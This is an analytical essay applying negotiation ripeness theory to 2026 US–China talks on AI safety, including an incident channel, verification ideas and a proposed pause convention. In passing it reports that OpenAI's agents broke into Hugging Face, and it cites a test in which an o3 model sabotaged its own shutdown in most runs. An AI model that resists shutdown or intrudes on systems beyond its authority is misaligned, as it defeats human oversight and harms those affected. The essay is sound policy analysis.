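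On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology. He also repeated that whoever wins at AI wins. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls the announcement a new move for him, but reports no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. On 19 November he had promised to block "globalist regulation". That promise is compatible with joint guardrails if he objects to international bodies but accepts a deal between two presidents.

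### Talking for side effects

Zartman borrows a distinction from the strategist Fred Iklé to exclude insincere talks from his theory. A government may negotiate to reach an agreement, or it may negotiate for side effects, which are benefits it gets even without one, such as improving its image, gaining time or learning about the other side.

Both presidents had reasons to want the image of cooperation. KJZZ reports that Trump made his announcement after technology outages led him to replace his cyber director and after midterm voters in both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres. A promise of joint guardrails let him respond to worried voters without regulating any company. Xi could present China as the responsible power, as he had in Shanghai. An exchange about testing would also help each government judge how well the other understands its own models.

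Delay is a less convincing motive. China might use talks to put off new export controls while it builds up its chip industry, but the talks did not stop Washington from tightening its controls in November.

The Lima sentence is the best evidence that the two governments sometimes want an agreement for its own sake. It took a year and risked annoying Russia, and they could have found an easier way to get a good headline. Sullivan helped to secure the sentence and has reason to stress how hard it was, but he attributes the difficulty to something specific, Russia's opposition.

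Thin results could also reflect a lack of capacity rather than insincerity. Asia Society argues that both governments lack an institution with the technical knowledge to judge advanced models and the authority to act on its findings. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing models, but it cannot stop a company from releasing one. The White House removed the center's new head four days into the job in April 2026 because he had worked for Anthropic. China has no evaluator with clear authority. The two presidents could therefore sincerely agree to exchange test results but have no institution able to arrange the exchange.

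Iklé's distinction is also hard to apply to an incident channel, because he counted keeping in contact as a side effect of negotiation, and here the two sides are negotiating about contact itself. A better test is whether they do the tedious work that brings no publicity, such as naming staff and agreeing on thresholds.

### A stalemate over narrower dangers

The two governments may be ripe for agreement on particular dangers, though not on the race. In May Singer argued that neither government could contain some kinds of misuse alone. A terrorist could use a model from either country to attack the other, so neither can remove the danger by getting further ahead. This is a kind of deadlock, and the harm both expect is what makes it painful. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments worried about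 terrorists and criminal gangs.

The timing supports this reading. Mythos appeared in April 2026, and preparations for the Beijing talks began within weeks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in September Bessent proposed an alert system that would suit such incidents. Asia Society suggests the misuse of AI to build chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as an early subject for technical exchange, because neither government wants other countries or groups to be able to build them.

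But Bessent still calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so he evidently thinks the United States can protect itself from some of these dangers without China's help. The Lima sentence also came well before the alarm over Mythos. An analyst has to name the narrow problem before the two sides agree about it, to avoid the old charge of circularity. Accidents involving autonomous agents are the obvious choice for the next round, because the governments have promised a channel for them but have not yet shown they will use it.

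### A by-product of the trade truce

The stalemate behind the 2026 talks may have been over tariffs and rare earths rather than AI. Asia Society notes that Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the dialogue because it grew out of the trade negotiations. The Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI, and Bessent's small staff has to coordinate many agencies that know more about the subject. His Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, also leads China's side of the trade negotiations. On this reading, the two presidents had a reason to keep meeting because of the trade truce, and the AI talks were something they could announce.

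The trade truce explains the choice of negotiators and the link to summits well. It cannot explain the 2024 talks in Geneva and Lima, which came before the 2025 trade war, although Beijing also used those talks to steady relations. It also does not explain the sudden American interest in an emergency channel, since the truce was about six months old when Mythos appeared. Washington also kept chip controls out of the New York discussion of AI, which suggests it wanted to keep the two subjects separate.

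The November chip restrictions did not stop the presidents from discussing AI, but they did not end the trade truce either, so the episode cannot show whether the AI talks depend on the truce. The clearest test would be a collapse of the truce, which runs until 10 January 2027.

### Managing risk without a stalemate

Officials in both administrations have described the talks as a way to make competition safer. In 2024, the White House called open lines of communication part of "responsibly managing competition". Sullivan wrote that the Lima sentence proved the two countries could manage risks while competing vigorously. Bessent said in November that they should combine competition with responsible leadership. The Chinese economist Cui Fan told Global Times that Washington appears to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage.

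This reading fits the commitments best, because none of them limits the AI either country can build. A government that expects to win can still want a hotline to keep an accident from becoming a war. It does not have to perceive a stalemate, and it needs only enough trust to believe the other side will sometimes answer.

A useful safety measure could, however, make the larger conflict less ripe. Suppose that in the earlier payoff illustration, where the numbers are arbitrary, the channel cuts the chance of a disaster, q, from 0.1 to 0.05. Racing is then worth 45 to the more confident government and 25 to the less confident one, while an agreement to limit the race is still worth 12. Both governments now prefer to race, whereas the less confident one preferred the agreement before.

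If these talks are serious negotiations, they count against Zartman's first proposition, at least for small agreements. A defender of the theory can reply that it concerns attempts to settle a conflict, and that talks about accidents leave the US–China conflict unchanged. This reply is stronger here than for the 1963 test ban, because the officials separate the talks from the competition. But if the reply is right, the theory explains little about the agreements the two governments are most likely to reach soon.

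Risk management alone cannot explain why the talks lapsed in 2025 and resumed in 2026, since an emergency channel would have been useful throughout. The shock of Mythos and the summits that followed the trade truce explain the timing better.

### What each reading predicts

The four readings lead to different predictions for the next round of talks. The predictions below are inferences, since no official or scholar has set them out this way.

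| Reading | Expected in the next round | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ripeness on narrow dangers | Named contacts and thresholds for specific accidents, with faster progress after new incidents | A serious new incident brings no warning and no progress |
| Side effects | Friendly statements and more meetings, but no operating details | Either government accepts a costly duty that gets little publicity |
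| By-product of the trade truce | Progress if the truce is extended, postponement if it fails | AI talks continue after the truce collapses |
| Risk management | Cheap measures that help both sides, with no limits on models or chips | The governments begin bargaining over limits on training |

More than one reading could be right. Trump may want publicity while his officials want a working channel, and both may depend on the truce for the chance to meet. A slow start would also be consistent with several of these readings. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years, and Chris McGuire told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, VOA reported.

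The most informative event would be a warning from one government to the other about an embarrassing accident. If Washington told Beijing, before journalists found out, that an American company had lost control of its agents, it would be accepting some damage to its image to reduce a danger. That would be hard to explain as negotiating for side effects, though it would not show that either government had stopped trying to win.

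### The talks as degrees of readiness

Under the original ripeness theory, the conflict over the AI race has been unripe since 2024, despite the talks. Pruitt's readiness theory can describe what did change as shifts in each government's motivation and optimism.

American motivation was moderate under Biden, whose officials worried about extreme risks. It was low when Trump took office, and the dialogue stopped even though Beijing had expected another round. Mythos raised American motivation again. Trump's remark that AI might be "too super" suggests a further rise, especially since he had dismissed such warnings in September. But one remark is weak evidence, and he still wants the United States to win.

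China's motivation to negotiate has grown, and its reasons have changed. In 2024 its delegates cared mostly about stable relations and export controls. By autumn 2026 the state security minister had publicly described American models as a possible threat to China's infrastructure. This concern gives Beijing a reason to discuss AI itself, although it still wants better chips.

Optimism is harder to judge. Both governments evidently think they can agree on an incident channel, but neither has shown much sign of expecting the other to accept limits on its best models. The discussions before the Beijing summit were quiet, like the private contacts that built optimism in Pruitt's cases, but later meetings have mostly been brief and attached to trade talks or summits. Chhabra and Center no longer represent the United States, so any trust they built in Geneva is probably gone.

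Exploratory contacts need less readiness than full negotiations, so it is unsurprising that the two governments talk about accidents but refuse to limit the AI race. But Pruitt's theory sets no threshold for readiness, so an analyst could fit it to almost any sequence of meetings. The theory would get a better test if the governments used the incident channel. If the channel works and they go on to compare tests of dangerous AI abilities, the experience has probably raised their optimism. If it works but they still refuse to discuss anything harder, they probably lack motivation, and more successful contacts of the same kind may not provide it.

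## The case for waiting until the conflict ripens

If the AI race is unripe, one response is to hold back proposals for limiting it until both governments feel they are in a stalemate, though they could keep discussing accidents in the meantime. Nobody appears to have made this case for AI in full, but it can be pieced together from ripeness theory as five premises.

1. Proposals made before a conflict is ripe fail.
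2. Failed attempts use up trust and attention that a later attempt will need.
3. A costly deadlock or a serious scare will come.
4. It will come while an agreement is still possible.
5. The two governments will then act.

The argument depends on all five. For instance, if failed attempts do little harm, there is no reason to wait, even when most attempts will fail.

### What early attempts cost

Some evidence supports the claim that early proposals fail. Six attempts to mediate the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict had no effect on the violence. Zartman thinks that even Jimmy Carter, a skilled mediator, had no chance of settling the war in southern Sudan in the early 1990s, because the elements of ripeness were missing.

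PIN•Points (2015), the magazine of a network of negotiation scholars that includes Zartman, called it folly to convene talks on Syria in Geneva in January 2014, when the opposition was weak and divided and President Bashar al-Assad's government still believed it could hold on. It gave a similar explanation for the broken ceasefires in eastern Ukraine, where Western sanctions had not yet produced a stalemate. Both judgements were made after the failures, so they are open to the old charge that ripeness theory is circular.

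The best support for the claim about attention is a 1997 report that Zartman quotes. In it, Marrack Goulding, a UN under-secretary-general, advised the secretary-general to be selective and to recommend action only where "the investment of scarce resources is likely to produce a good return". Washington's resources are scarce too, since Bessent's small staff handles AI as well as trade. A long argument about inspecting data centres could take officials away from the incident channel, which they are more likely to finish. If the United States proposed a cap on training now, it could also damage trust, because Chinese officials might take the proposal as proof that American talk of safety is meant to preserve an American lead.

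But Goulding was advising an organisation that had to choose among many conflicts. The United States and China are parties to this conflict and cannot work on a more promising one instead.

Early failures also did not prevent later success in the theory's own cases. El Salvador's talks failed three times before the negotiations that ended the war, and Crocker's plan for Angola and Namibia was years old when the parties accepted it. Zartman expects parties at a ripe moment to take up old proposals that were made before the conflict was ripe. These cases are a biased sample, because a conflict in which an early failure ruined the chances of peace would not appear among the theory's successes. Even so, the evidence that early proposals usually fail is much stronger than the evidence that they hurt the chances of later ones.

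### Whether a stalemate will come

Zartman offers a psychological reason to expect deadlock. According to prospect theory, people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain of the same size. A government that has invested heavily in a conflict therefore tends to escalate rather than accept the loss, until it is stuck. The United States and China have both invested heavily in AI, so the same could happen to them.

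A change of leader can also help a conflict ripen. Stedman's study of Rhodesia found that a new leader may see a stalemate that the previous one did not, even in the same circumstances. In South Africa, F. W. de Klerk saw the weakness of white rule more clearly than Botha had. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so at least one of the two countries will have a new leader by then.

A third party that threatens both sides might also make a conflict ripe. *PIN•Points* credits the rise of Hamas with creating the ripe moment for Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization at Oslo in 1993. Terrorists armed with AI, or AI systems that nobody controlled, could pose such a threat to the United States and China.

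None of this makes a stalemate certain. In the same 2015 editorial, *PIN•Points* suggested that the rise of Islamic State might be creating a hurting stalemate between Assad and his other opponents. But the war did not end in a settlement, and rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The editorial's suggestion is only one cautious forecast, but it came from people who knew the theory well. Zartman concedes that the theory does not show when a party will stop trying to break out of a stalemate and start looking for a deal.

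The psychological argument also has a weakness, because a government that hates to accept a loss may keep racing long after others can see the deadlock. With AI, it might never have to face a deadlock, since the race brings benefits while it continues and each country can measure success in its own way. A new leader could also be more confident of winning than the last.

### Whether it will come in time

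The hopeful precedents are crises that frightened leaders without causing irreparable damage. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline and the test ban. In the spring of 2015, *PIN•Points* described the moment as ripe for Iran because of sanctions and for the West because of the threat of an Iranian bomb. The negotiators completed their agreement that July, before Iran had a bomb. The AI incidents of 2026 did little damage, so it is reasonable to hope that more small accidents will come before a large one.

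However, people can draw lessons from the missile crisis only because it did not end in nuclear war. Zartman warns about this kind of brinkmanship. To ripen a conflict, he writes, one has to escalate it to a stalemate, then escalate it further until it hurts, and even then work toward a sense of impending catastrophe.

Leaders in a war can watch the danger grow as the armies move, but an AI disaster might come without that gradual warning. The event that convinced both governments to negotiate might be irreversible. For example, they could not recall a dangerous model once copies had spread, even if both wanted to cooperate. One country might also gain a decisive lead first, if such a lead is possible, and would then have little reason to bargain.

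A ripe moment can also come too late for the best agreement. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have left no country with atomic weapons, at a time when only the United States had any. By the time the superpowers avoided war in 1962, both had large arsenals, and the agreements they reached the following year left those arsenals intact. A late agreement on AI might be similarly modest, especially if cheating becomes harder to detect in time.

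Waiting could also provoke the disaster. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson argues that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on strategic weapons until it had caught up, but that China needs to talk now because it is behind and could be attacked. Xi might reasonably suppose that the United States would strike, perhaps with a cyberattack, before China finished building up its forces. He might then act first by taking control of Taiwan's chip factories. Ferguson thinks this would not require an invasion, since Beijing could begin by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports.

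Ferguson infers Xi's fears from China's position and offers little direct evidence of them. The state security minister's warnings about American models fit Ferguson's account, but they do not show that Beijing is considering such a move. If Ferguson is right, though, the years before China catches up are the most dangerous, and waiting would leave both governments without an agreement during those years.

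### Whether the governments would act

Washington and Beijing have responded to a scare before, agreeing to set up a channel for AI incidents about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union took eight months to agree on a hotline.

But the channel committed them to very little, and by mid-November they had still not announced how it would work. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump was more willing to approve the talks because he was confident in the American lead. If so, waiting until Trump lost that confidence could mean missing a chance to talk.

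A ripe moment may also be too short to use. Holbrooke, who negotiated the end of the Bosnian war, compared the right time to the point in a tennis serve when the ball is neither rising nor falling. He could use the moment because he needed little more than the parties' consent and a map. Negotiators on AI would need much more, since the monitoring equipment in Plan A would take one or two years to develop. If a fright brought the parties to the table but faded within weeks, it would be gone before anyone could check compliance. Zartman notes that a long ripe moment is also risky, because the parties feel less urgency about using it.

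### A worked illustration

A simple model shows how much the argument depends on these last two premises. Suppose that ripe moments arrive at random at an average rate of r a year, and that the governments use a share s of them to reach an agreement. Irreversible outcomes, such as a disaster or a decisive lead, arrive at random at rate d. Used moments therefore arrive at rate sr, and the chance that one comes before an irreversible outcome is

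sr ÷ (sr + d)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that r is 0.2 (one ripe moment every five years on average) and d is 0.1 (one irreversible outcome every ten years on average). If the governments use a quarter of their ripe moments, the chance of agreement in time is 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or one third. If they use three-quarters, it is 0.15 ÷ 0.25, or 60 per cent.

| Assumption | Chance of agreement in time |
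|---|---|
| A quarter of ripe moments used | 33% |
| Three-quarters used | 60% |
| All used | 67% |
| A quarter used, d halved to 0.05 | 50% |
| A quarter used, agreement possible for only five years | 18% |
| Three-quarters used, agreement possible for only five years | 43% |

Governments that used every ripe moment would still fail one time in three, even though ripe moments are twice as common as irreversible outcomes. The five-year rows allow for the possibility that an agreement will become impossible to police. Their values are the first formula multiplied by 1 − e^(−5(sr + d)), the chance that within five years either governments use a ripe moment or an irreversible outcome occurs.

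The model also shows that the case for waiting depends on whether early attempts make a later ripe moment harder or easier to use. If early attempts used up trust and so lowered s from 0.75 to 0.5, the chance would fall from 60 to 50 per cent. If they left the governments with terms and contacts ready and so raised s from 0.25 to 0.5, the chance would rise from 33 to 50 per cent. The evidence from past negotiations mostly suggests that early attempts do not make a later ripe moment harder to use.

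The formula assumes that r, s and d stay constant, but d could rise as AI becomes more capable, which would make waiting riskier. The share s could fall after each missed moment if, as Zartman expects, the parties lose faith in negotiation, or it could rise if they learn from the failure. The model treats an agreement as the end of the danger, although agreements can collapse. It also counts a decisive American lead as a failure, though many American officials would call it a success.

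The most doubtful assumption is that ripe moments and irreversible outcomes occur independently. The same kind of dangerous event may produce either, depending on luck. In that case, brinkmanship that doubled the number of dangerous events would double both r and d. The chance of agreement in time would stay at one third or 60 per cent, and the governments would only learn the outcome sooner.

### "Not ripe" as an excuse

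Anyone who dislikes a proposed agreement can say that the time is not ripe. Zartman acknowledges that chapters by Hurwitz and Rubin in *Timing the De-Escalation of International Conflicts* (Thorson and Kriesberg, 1991) warn that people could use the idea as an excuse for inaction. The excuse is hard to challenge because the evidence of ripeness is usually faint and governments hide it.

An honest judgement can have the same effect. Baker applied something close to the theory when he judged in 1991 that Yugoslavia was not ready for talks, and the danger he was waiting for turned out to be a series of wars. Nobody can show that an earlier American effort would have prevented them, but much can depend on one official's impression from a short visit.

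Zartman rejects this use of his theory. He and de Soto write in their handbook that "the absence of ripeness is not a valid reason for inaction". Crocker, who waited longer than most, also insisted that unripeness is no reason for a mediator to walk away. It would be easier to detect when officials were using unripeness as an excuse if those who called the AI race unripe also said what would change their minds, such as a failed attempt to slow China's progress or an accident that neither country could blame on the other. Officials who could not name anything would be opposing an agreement outright.

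### Opposing agreement at any time

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argue that the United States should never accept arms control limits on AI. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They believe China wants arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would make American companies comply, and because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down.

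They also think that inspectors could never verify an agreement. The same model can do legal work, help with a phishing attack and design proteins in a single day without changing in any way an inspector could see. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor compliance during the Cold War. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent instead of negotiating.

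Dodge and Hochberg's argument implies that a ripe moment would be a trap, although they do not discuss ripeness. In the earlier payoff illustration, the confident government would agree before a scare only if it put the chance of its rival's compliance at 86 per cent or more. If the scare doubled its estimate of the risk of disaster, the government would agree at 43 per cent, provided that being cheated did no more harm than before. Fear would have made it willing to accept a greater risk of being cheated, even though its rival would be no more honest. This is a serious objection to relying on fear to produce an agreement.

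Dodge and Hochberg's case is much stronger against limits on training than against an incident channel, where a country would gain little by cheating. Their argument about verification is also weaker than they claim. Inspectors would struggle to judge what a model is for, but the MIRI draft and Plan A would have them count and monitor chips instead. Dodge and Hochberg say this cannot work, and cite smuggling as evidence that enforcement is hard. But their policy of denial also requires the United States to track these chips, and to do so without China's help.

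The historical examples are mixed. By their own account, the other signatories knew Germany was violating the Versailles treaty and lacked the will to respond, so better inspection would not have saved the treaty. The Soviet Union did cheat on some agreements. Yet the world now has about 12,300 nuclear warheads, by Ferguson's count, compared with more than 60,000 in the American and Soviet arsenals at their peaks. Treaties accompanied much of that reduction, but so did the end of the Cold War, which fits Dodge and Hochberg's view that political goals matter more than weapons.

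They are least convincing about what happens if the United States wins. They cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. They conclude that AI systems are developing "a mind of their own" and that controlling the spread of AI is "incredibly important". But keeping China behind would not make American models easier to control. The advantage might not last either, given the estimates they cite that Western control of key supplies has a half-life of five to ten years.

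Ferguson, writing a month earlier, also believed that China is behind and wants an agreement for that reason, but he reached the opposite conclusion. He argues that a weaker country that fears attack has a real interest in limits that protect it. He proposes that the two countries use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading to anyone else, much as the nuclear powers did with the bomb. China would then have to stop its companies from releasing their best models openly, which would be an early, visible test of whether it meant to comply.

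Ferguson's argument has a gap on the American side. He gives Washington reasons for restraint, including its debts and the limits of its power in the recent war with Iran, but the Trump administration has not accepted them. China might also lose its motive if it caught up, as Dodge and Hochberg would predict. An agreement that China accepted out of weakness would therefore need to give it a reason to stay once it caught up.

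## How ripeness could be cultivated

Crocker wrote that a lack of ripeness "does not tell us to walk away and do nothing". He thought it should help a mediator identify the obstacles and manage the conflict until a settlement became possible. Zartman draws two policies from this advice. Positioning means preparing ideas, channels and relationships so that negotiators can use a ripe moment when it comes. Ripening means acting to lead the parties to perceive a stalemate, pain or a way out.

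In the earlier rate illustration, positioning raises s, the share of ripe moments that governments use, and ripening raises r, the rate at which such moments arrive. The chance of agreement depends on the product rs, so doubling either helps equally. But positioning is usually safer because it doesn't require making the conflict worse.

### Positioning

Crocker learned in southern Africa to stay available to the parties while he waited. The United States and China have no mediator, so they have to stay available to each other. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and The Straits Times reported that a fourth meeting was likely in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. But summits depend on good relations, and new administrations replace the officials who prepare the meetings.

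Unofficial experts provide more continuity. They meet in Track Two, private discussions that think tanks and universities usually organise. Officials can use these meetings to test fresh ideas, which Crocker advised mediators to offer. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) gives an example from Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council. Direct military talks between the two countries stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Beran says that American officials used Track Two to float ideas about the attendees and agenda for renewed talks, then negotiated through formal channels. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military talks in 2023.

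Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who took part in Track Two meetings on military AI, told the same outlet that years of quiet discussion made the 2024 sentence on human control of nuclear weapons possible. Sullivan stresses official negotiation in his account of that sentence, and Beran and Shanahan are judging work they took part in. Their examples are still the best evidence that positioning has helped these two governments, although both agreements were modest.

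Crocker also advised keeping new ideas loose and not getting stuck on details early. That advice is hard to follow on AI, because a proposal such as the MIRI draft depends on exact thresholds that will go out of date. Outside experts could work out the details while officials avoid committing to them. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology who joined several discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in summer 2026, says people speak more candidly when they do not have to reach a public consensus.

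Basic principles can become the building blocks of a settlement. Western and Chinese scientists have drafted some through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which held four meetings between 2023 and 2025. In Beijing in March 2024, they recommended banning AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their creators. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the IDAIS meeting in Venice that September, called on governments to prepare for emergencies and support independent research on verification.

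Neither government has adopted these red lines. Their principles concern human control of weapons, and the Shenzhen understanding has no agreed text. The wording will matter because the Pentagon announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous*).

Crocker wanted the mediator to become an indispensable channel for negotiation. The closest counterpart on AI is the official US–China channel for AI incidents. Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) reports that the two sides had discussed alerting each other to incidents serious enough to affect national security. The channel will not become indispensable until officials agree on which incidents qualify and begin to rely on it.

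His last piece of advice was to find an acceptable mechanism for negotiating and a suitable format for recording an agreement. A joint committee of two international standards bodies might serve for technical questions. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay that was a runner-up in a contest, notes that American and Chinese engineers already draft AI standards there. The engineers could agree on how to measure dangerous abilities before their governments agreed on what to do about them, as technicians did in commercial aviation. But the committee could not make a company publish its results or act on them.

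### Preparing the parties

Zartman adds seven tasks from research on prenegotiation, the period before formal talks. The comparison with AI below is an inference.

| Task | Closest counterpart on AI | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the parties | Two governments and about two dozen leading AI developers | The governments lead, and companies have no agreed role |
| Identify the issues and set aside those that nobody can resolve | Separating AI accidents from export controls | Washington kept chip controls out of the September discussion |
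| Discuss alternatives to the present course | The MIRI draft, Plan A and proposals to slow development | Detailed drafts without a government sponsor |
| Build bridges | Unofficial and semi-official dialogues | Regular meetings, and some ideas that officials used |
| Clarify the costs and risks of a settlement | Research on verification | Designs and cost estimates, but no system that the two rivals have tried |
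| Establish requitement | Incident warnings and exchanges of testing methods | Promises, with no public record of an exchange |
| Secure domestic support | Open letters and briefings by former officials | Support among AI workers, but mixed signals from Trump |

Separating the issues may be the most useful of these tasks. *The Combined Ripeness Model* (Gunter, 2011) describes Richard Haass's advice to break a conflict into smaller parts, because each settlement builds trust and shows that progress is possible. Israel and Jordan, for example, made peace without resolving the rest of the Middle East conflict.

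China Central Television, the state broadcaster, suggested a similar approach before the September talks. It asked the two sides to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from technological competition, and Washington to show that any rules would also bind American companies. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, argues that Washington had largely met the second request by restricting releases from Anthropic and OpenAI. But the administration has kept its system for approving models secret, so Beijing cannot easily check this. The first request is harder to meet, because Washington defends its chip controls as security measures and Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back.

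Semi-official meetings help connect the two sides. In August 2026 Chinese officials and scholars met American representatives, including some from the Asia Society, for a third "Track 1.5" dialogue in Beijing. The state-run Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) credits earlier sessions with concrete proposals but does not list any.

To establish requitement, the governments could test verification before agreeing to any limits. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, suggest the Joint Verification Experiment as a model. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site to compare ways of checking limits on underground tests. On AI, each country could let the other's engineers monitor one harmless training run. This would test the equipment and show whether each side kept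 a small promise. However, the superpowers had signed a treaty limiting such tests in 1974, so the experiment helped them verify a limit they had already accepted.

Supporters of talks also have to win over sceptics at home. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials expect safety talks to reveal Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. This prospect may persuade sceptical Americans, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say less.

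### A pause agreed in advance

A ripe moment may last only weeks, so governments could decide beforehand how to respond. In February 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a convention to govern an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. He published the idea through the research organisation Forethought as unfinished work that he did not plan to pursue. The convention would work in four steps.

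1. Experts would define a threshold for the start of the explosion, using AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guides. A panel would decide when AI had crossed it.
2. The United States would promise in advance to pause the most advanced AI development for one month after the panel's decision.
3. It would hold a convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not, for example, steal the weights of American models.
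4. The delegates would draft treaties on AI and on the problems that rapid progress could bring, from new weapons to competition for resources in space.

MacAskill wants the threshold to come late enough for political leaders to see what is happening, but before one country has far more power than the others. The panel's announcement would give leaders a deadline, as a looming catastrophe does in Zartman's account. It would also turn a gradual change into a single event that politicians could respond to. The delegates would have better AI to advise them than negotiators have today.

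The leading country would have the most to gain from racing just when it had promised to stop. MacAskill replies that a pause would make theft, supply cuts or a pre-emptive attack less likely, and that the country would lose little by pausing if it were much more than a month ahead. With a lead of about six months, the United States might be able to accept that loss, but the panel could not force a president to keep the promise. MacAskill suggests that AI researchers could refuse to continue their work if the government broke its promise.

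Verification is another problem, because China could attend only if it could prove that it had paused. The governments would therefore need working monitoring equipment well before the panel made its decision. MacAskill also expects the United States to control most of the convention's decisions, since it would be unlikely to accept the plan otherwise. Beijing would have to stop its most advanced work in return for a chance to give its views, which is a weak way out.

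The threshold could also come too late or never. MacAskill concedes that the plan would fail if the explosion took only days or weeks, unless governments had arranged for the pause to begin automatically. A reader of his proposal objected that the panel might announce an explosion when there was none, and that governments might neglect gradual dangers while waiting for one. The same reader thought some countries would make large concessions because they never expected to honour them. Such concessions could make an agreement easier to sign, but the agreement would break down if the threshold arrived.

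### Ripening by persuasion

Zartman recommends persuasion when some objective signs of stalemate already exist. When Henry Kissinger mediated Israel's withdrawals in Sinai in the 1970s, and when Crocker mediated in Angola, each told the parties that they had no real alternative to a settlement and that the conflict was hurting them badly. Gunter argues that outsiders cannot tell parties they are in a stalemate, because each party has to perceive it for itself. The two views are compatible if a mediator can point to evidence but cannot make leaders accept it.

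Experts have produced much more shared evidence about AI's dangers than about whether either country can win the AI race. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), written with more than 100 other experts, reviews research on AI's abilities and risks. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser. In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed research that scientists in different countries could share, including ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Such work can make both governments expect pain, but a leader can accept all of this evidence and still want to win.

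The same is true of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed in 2026. They warned that AI development might accelerate beyond human ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not say how. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, according to the Center for American Progress.

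The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for three things in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, namely independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, which it could do without Chinese help, but global cooperation needs both the US and Chinese governments.

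These appeals had little immediate effect in Washington, where Bessent ruled out a pause and Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown. After the Shenzhen summit, however, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd reports. He would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", and still said the United States was leading "by a lot". Trump therefore seems more willing to see a way out on safety, but no closer to perceiving a stalemate. The appeals may have contributed to this change, but so may the summer's incidents, the midterm elections and his meetings with Xi.

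American warnings could make Chinese leaders more afraid of an AI accident. The Center for American Progress argues that an AI system that caused chaos across China would threaten the Communist Party's rule, and that Chinese leaders probably worry most about an American company releasing a dangerous model in haste. It proposed starting the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and then taking questions from Chinese officials. The briefing would give those officials evidence of a danger that exists regardless of which country is ahead. They might still conclude that Washington should control its own companies, which would not require China to accept any limits.

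The think tank also proposed five results for the September meetings:

- an emergency channel
- a joint definition of a genuine security threat
- a working group on the pace of development
- a commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control
- a statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control

The governments announced a channel and a dialogue later that month, although American officials were already considering an alert system. The two governments do not appear to have agreed on the other three proposals in the form the think tank suggested. Bessent's agenda for November covered testing, human judgement and incident alerts, but not the pace of development.

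Brundage and Werner come closer to persuading Washington that it is in a stalemate. They argue that export controls only delay very powerful Chinese AI. China has enough skilled engineers, and each tenfold increase in computing power improves AI by much less than ten times, so the United States cannot rely on scale forever. This weakens the case for expecting a permanent lead, but a temporary lead could still be useful, and the American share of new computing power has grown since they wrote in April 2025.

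One proposal is to reassure Beijing that the United States does not intend to use AI to destabilise Communist Party rule. If Chinese leaders thought their survival was at stake, they might cut corners on safety, invade Taiwan sooner or concentrate their resources in one national AI company. An appeal to fear therefore has to show that the danger comes from the race and that restraint would reduce it. Otherwise, Chinese leaders could hear a warning about American models as a threat.

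### Ripening by manipulation

A mediator can also change the parties' circumstances instead of pointing them out. Zartman calls this manipulation and describes two forms. The mediator can offer the parties more to gain from a settlement, as Kissinger did with American aid in the second Sinai agreement, or limit what they can do in the conflict. Mediators can lose their neutrality by doing either.

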